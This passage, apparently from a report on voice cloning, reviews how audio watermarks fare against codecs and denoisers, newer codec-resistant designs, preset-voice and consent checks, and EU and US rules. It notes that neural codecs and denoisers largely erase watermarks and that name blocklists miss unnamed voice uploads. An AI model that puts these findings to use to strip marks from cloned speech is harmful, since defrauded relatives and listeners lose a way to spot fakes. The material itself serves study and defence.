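O'Reilly and colleagues tested five watermarks on 200 five-second speech clips under 28 transformations, at a 1% false alarm rate. After MP3 compression, the detectors found four of the five watermarks in every clip. After the four most damaging neural codecs, they found those four in at most 7% of clips. The paper describes detection as near zero for all five, but the fifth watermark, which is built into a vocoder, was still detected in 37 to 44% of clips after three of those codecs. After neural denoisers, which clean up noisy speech, the detectors found each watermark in at most 4%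 of clips.

If anything, these results overstate the watermarks' robustness, because the researchers set a separate detection threshold for each transformation. In real use, a detector would have to work without information about how a recording had been altered. *SoK* (2025), a survey that reproduced nine watermarking schemes, also found that none withstood every distortion it tested.

The weakness matters even when nobody is trying to remove the watermark. Chernin and Fetaya note that calls, video conferences and online platforms routinely pass speech through codecs and denoisers, so a watermark could disappear before the speech reaches the listener.

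### Watermarks designed to survive codecs

One response is to put the watermark into the vectors that a codec uses to rebuild the sound. Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026), in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, do this with a system called DeltaMark. EnCodec's encoder turns the speech into vectors, the embedder adds a change $d$ that depends only on the message, and EnCodec's decoder produces the marked speech. To see how much of the change survives another pass through the codec, they compared the recovered change $d'$ with the original:

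$$\text{share preserved} = \frac{d' \cdot d}{\|d\|^2}$$

At its highest tested bitrate, EnCodec preserved 0.46 of the embedder's learned change and 0.24 of a random change of the same size. The embedder had therefore learned directions that EnCodec encodes as part of the speech.

After four passes through EnCodec, the detector found DeltaMark in 89.3% of clips, compared with 11.2% for AudioSeal, a leading watermark that works on finished audio. A version of DeltaMark trained without the codec as a distortion still reached 87.0%, so most of the gain comes from where the watermark is embedded. But the full 16-bit message survived in only 24.6% of clips, and detection fell to 6.9% on TiCodec, a codec not used in training. White noise also made the detector flag 15.1% of unmarked clips, far above the intended 1%, so a genuine recording from a noisy line could be labelled as synthetic.

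DeltaMark also sounds worse than AudioSeal, with a PESQ score of 3.32 against 4.48. EnCodec causes part of the loss, since speech that passes through it without a watermark scores 3.89.

*NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) spreads a 16-bit message over all eight layers of another codec's codes. Average detection accuracy across six codec tests was 0.88, compared with 0.70 for AudioSeal and 0.5 for guessing. Three of the six tests used EnCodec, which was part of NeuMark's training. On a codec that compresses speech into a single stream of codes, accuracy was 0.50.

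Another response is to include codecs among the training distortions, but the results depend heavily on which codec is used. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, compared versions of a watermark that can be detected but carries no message. The version trained with EnCodec was detectable in 99.7% of clips after EnCodec but in fewer than 7% after any of five other codecs. It was detectable in only 21.0% of unaltered watermarked clips, probably because its detector was trained only on audio that had been through EnCodec.

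Training with two codecs that compress speech much more heavily gave broader protection. Detection was 97.9% after EnCodec and 77.2% after a codec not used in training. Juvela suggests that such codecs keep so little of the signal that the watermark has to be in an essential part of the speech. Detection after room echo was still only 25.4%, compared with 12.7% for a version trained without any codec and 81.7% for AudioSeal.

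Chernin and Fetaya combined codec training with error correction. They added one component at a time to an existing watermark and measured detection F1 on 200 clips.

| Version | F1, codec used in training | F1, TiCodec (not used in training) | Sound quality (PESQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original watermark | 0.029 | 0.029 | 4.018 |
| With a codec and other distortions in training | 0.994 | 0.895 | 3.061 |
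| With a detector that weights some moments more | 0.934 | 0.948 | 3.576 |
| With no watermark where it is most audible | 0.937 | 0.684 | 4.085 |
| With error correction (CRAW) | 0.982 | 0.838 | 4.005 |

The rows show a trade-off between robustness and sound quality. Codec training made the watermark robust but audible. Leaving it out of the places where it was most audible restored the quality but reduced robustness, and error correction then recovered more than half of the robustness lost on TiCodec. An F1 of 0.838 corresponds to finding about 73% of marked clips with 1% false alarms. This is much better than DeltaMark's 6.9% on the same codec, although the two studies used different clips and settings. The detector would still miss about one marked clip in four, and future codecs may discard other parts of the sound.

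### Preset voices and proof of consent

A watermark helps only after someone has made a clone. A company can also limit which voices its product will produce. OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o describes an early example of why this was necessary even without a malicious user. In rare cases during testing, the model unexpectedly began to speak in a voice like the user's. A model that continues a stream of audio can pick up a voice from it, much as a cloning model continues an audio prompt.

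OpenAI restricted GPT-4o to preset voices recorded with actors. While the model was speaking, a separate classifier compared the output with the chosen preset, and the system ended the conversation if the two did not match. OpenAI reported that the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in its internal tests. This task is easier than detecting cloned voices in general, because the classifier only has to compare the output with one known voice.

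Customers pay cloning services to copy a voice, so these services cannot rely on preset voices. Some ask for proof of consent instead. Microsoft's personal voice service, for example, requires a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement. Software can compare that recording with the sample to be cloned, but the check is reliable only if it can also confirm that a live person is speaking.

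When Consumer Reports examined six voice cloning products in 2025, four let its researchers clone a voice from public audio with no technical check that the speaker had consented. Services can also block clones of particular people, as ElevenLabs began doing in 2024 for candidates in major elections. A list of blocked names stops requests that name a celebrity, but not uploads of the same voice without the name. Such lists also won't include private people whose voices fraudsters copy to deceive their relatives.

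### The European Union's marking duty

The EU's AI Act requires providers of voice generators to mark their output in a form that software can read and to provide a way to detect it. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave generators already on the market until 2 December to comply, a grace period that has just ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

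The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the content that needs a mark. They define robustness as surviving both common alterations and deliberate attacks. No watermark in the tests above fully meets that definition. But the law requires only what is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art, so a provider can probably comply with a watermark that some codecs erase.

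Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the code generally calls for several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata and an inaudible watermark, because no single technique is enough. Re-recording the sound removes the metadata, but the watermark may survive because it is part of the sound.

Organisations that use a generator have a separate duty to tell people that a realistic imitation is artificial. Listeners must be able to notice the label without special tools, so a hidden watermark is not enough. People acting privately are exempt, even if they post a cloned voice on social media. The provider of the generator must still mark the file. The guidelines also exempt custom voices that help people with disabilities to communicate, provided the technology only transforms what the person wants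 to say.

The largest gap involves downloadable models. An open-source licence does not exempt a complete voice generator from marking its output, but a model released on its own is not a complete system, and the Commission only encourages its developer to build in marking. Someone who downloads such a model and runs it privately may never use a product that has to add a watermark. A fraudster who regularly earns money from voice clones would probably count as a professional user with a duty to disclose them, but is unlikely to do so.

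### Laws in the United States

In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers who use them generally need prior consent from the person they call. The ruling does not require consent from the person whose voice they imitate. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, federal trial courts no longer have to accept the agency's reading of that law. The ruling gives regulators a way to pursue identifiable callers, but it does little against criminals who hide their numbers or operate from abroad.

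The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill, would give every individual a right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and would make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorised ones (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, but it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins in January 2027. According to Piracy Monitor, a platform's liability would depend on whether it knew that a replica was unauthorised, and the act would override future state laws on replicas.

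Some states already have laws on synthetic voices. Since January 2025, California has refused to enforce contract terms that let a company replace a performer's work with a digital replica if the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiations. This rule protects performers in their dealings with employers but does not address fraud against families.

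Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice. It also lets a person sue anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice without permission. The developer of a general speech model that can clone voices can argue that the model's primary purpose is something else, such as reading books aloud.
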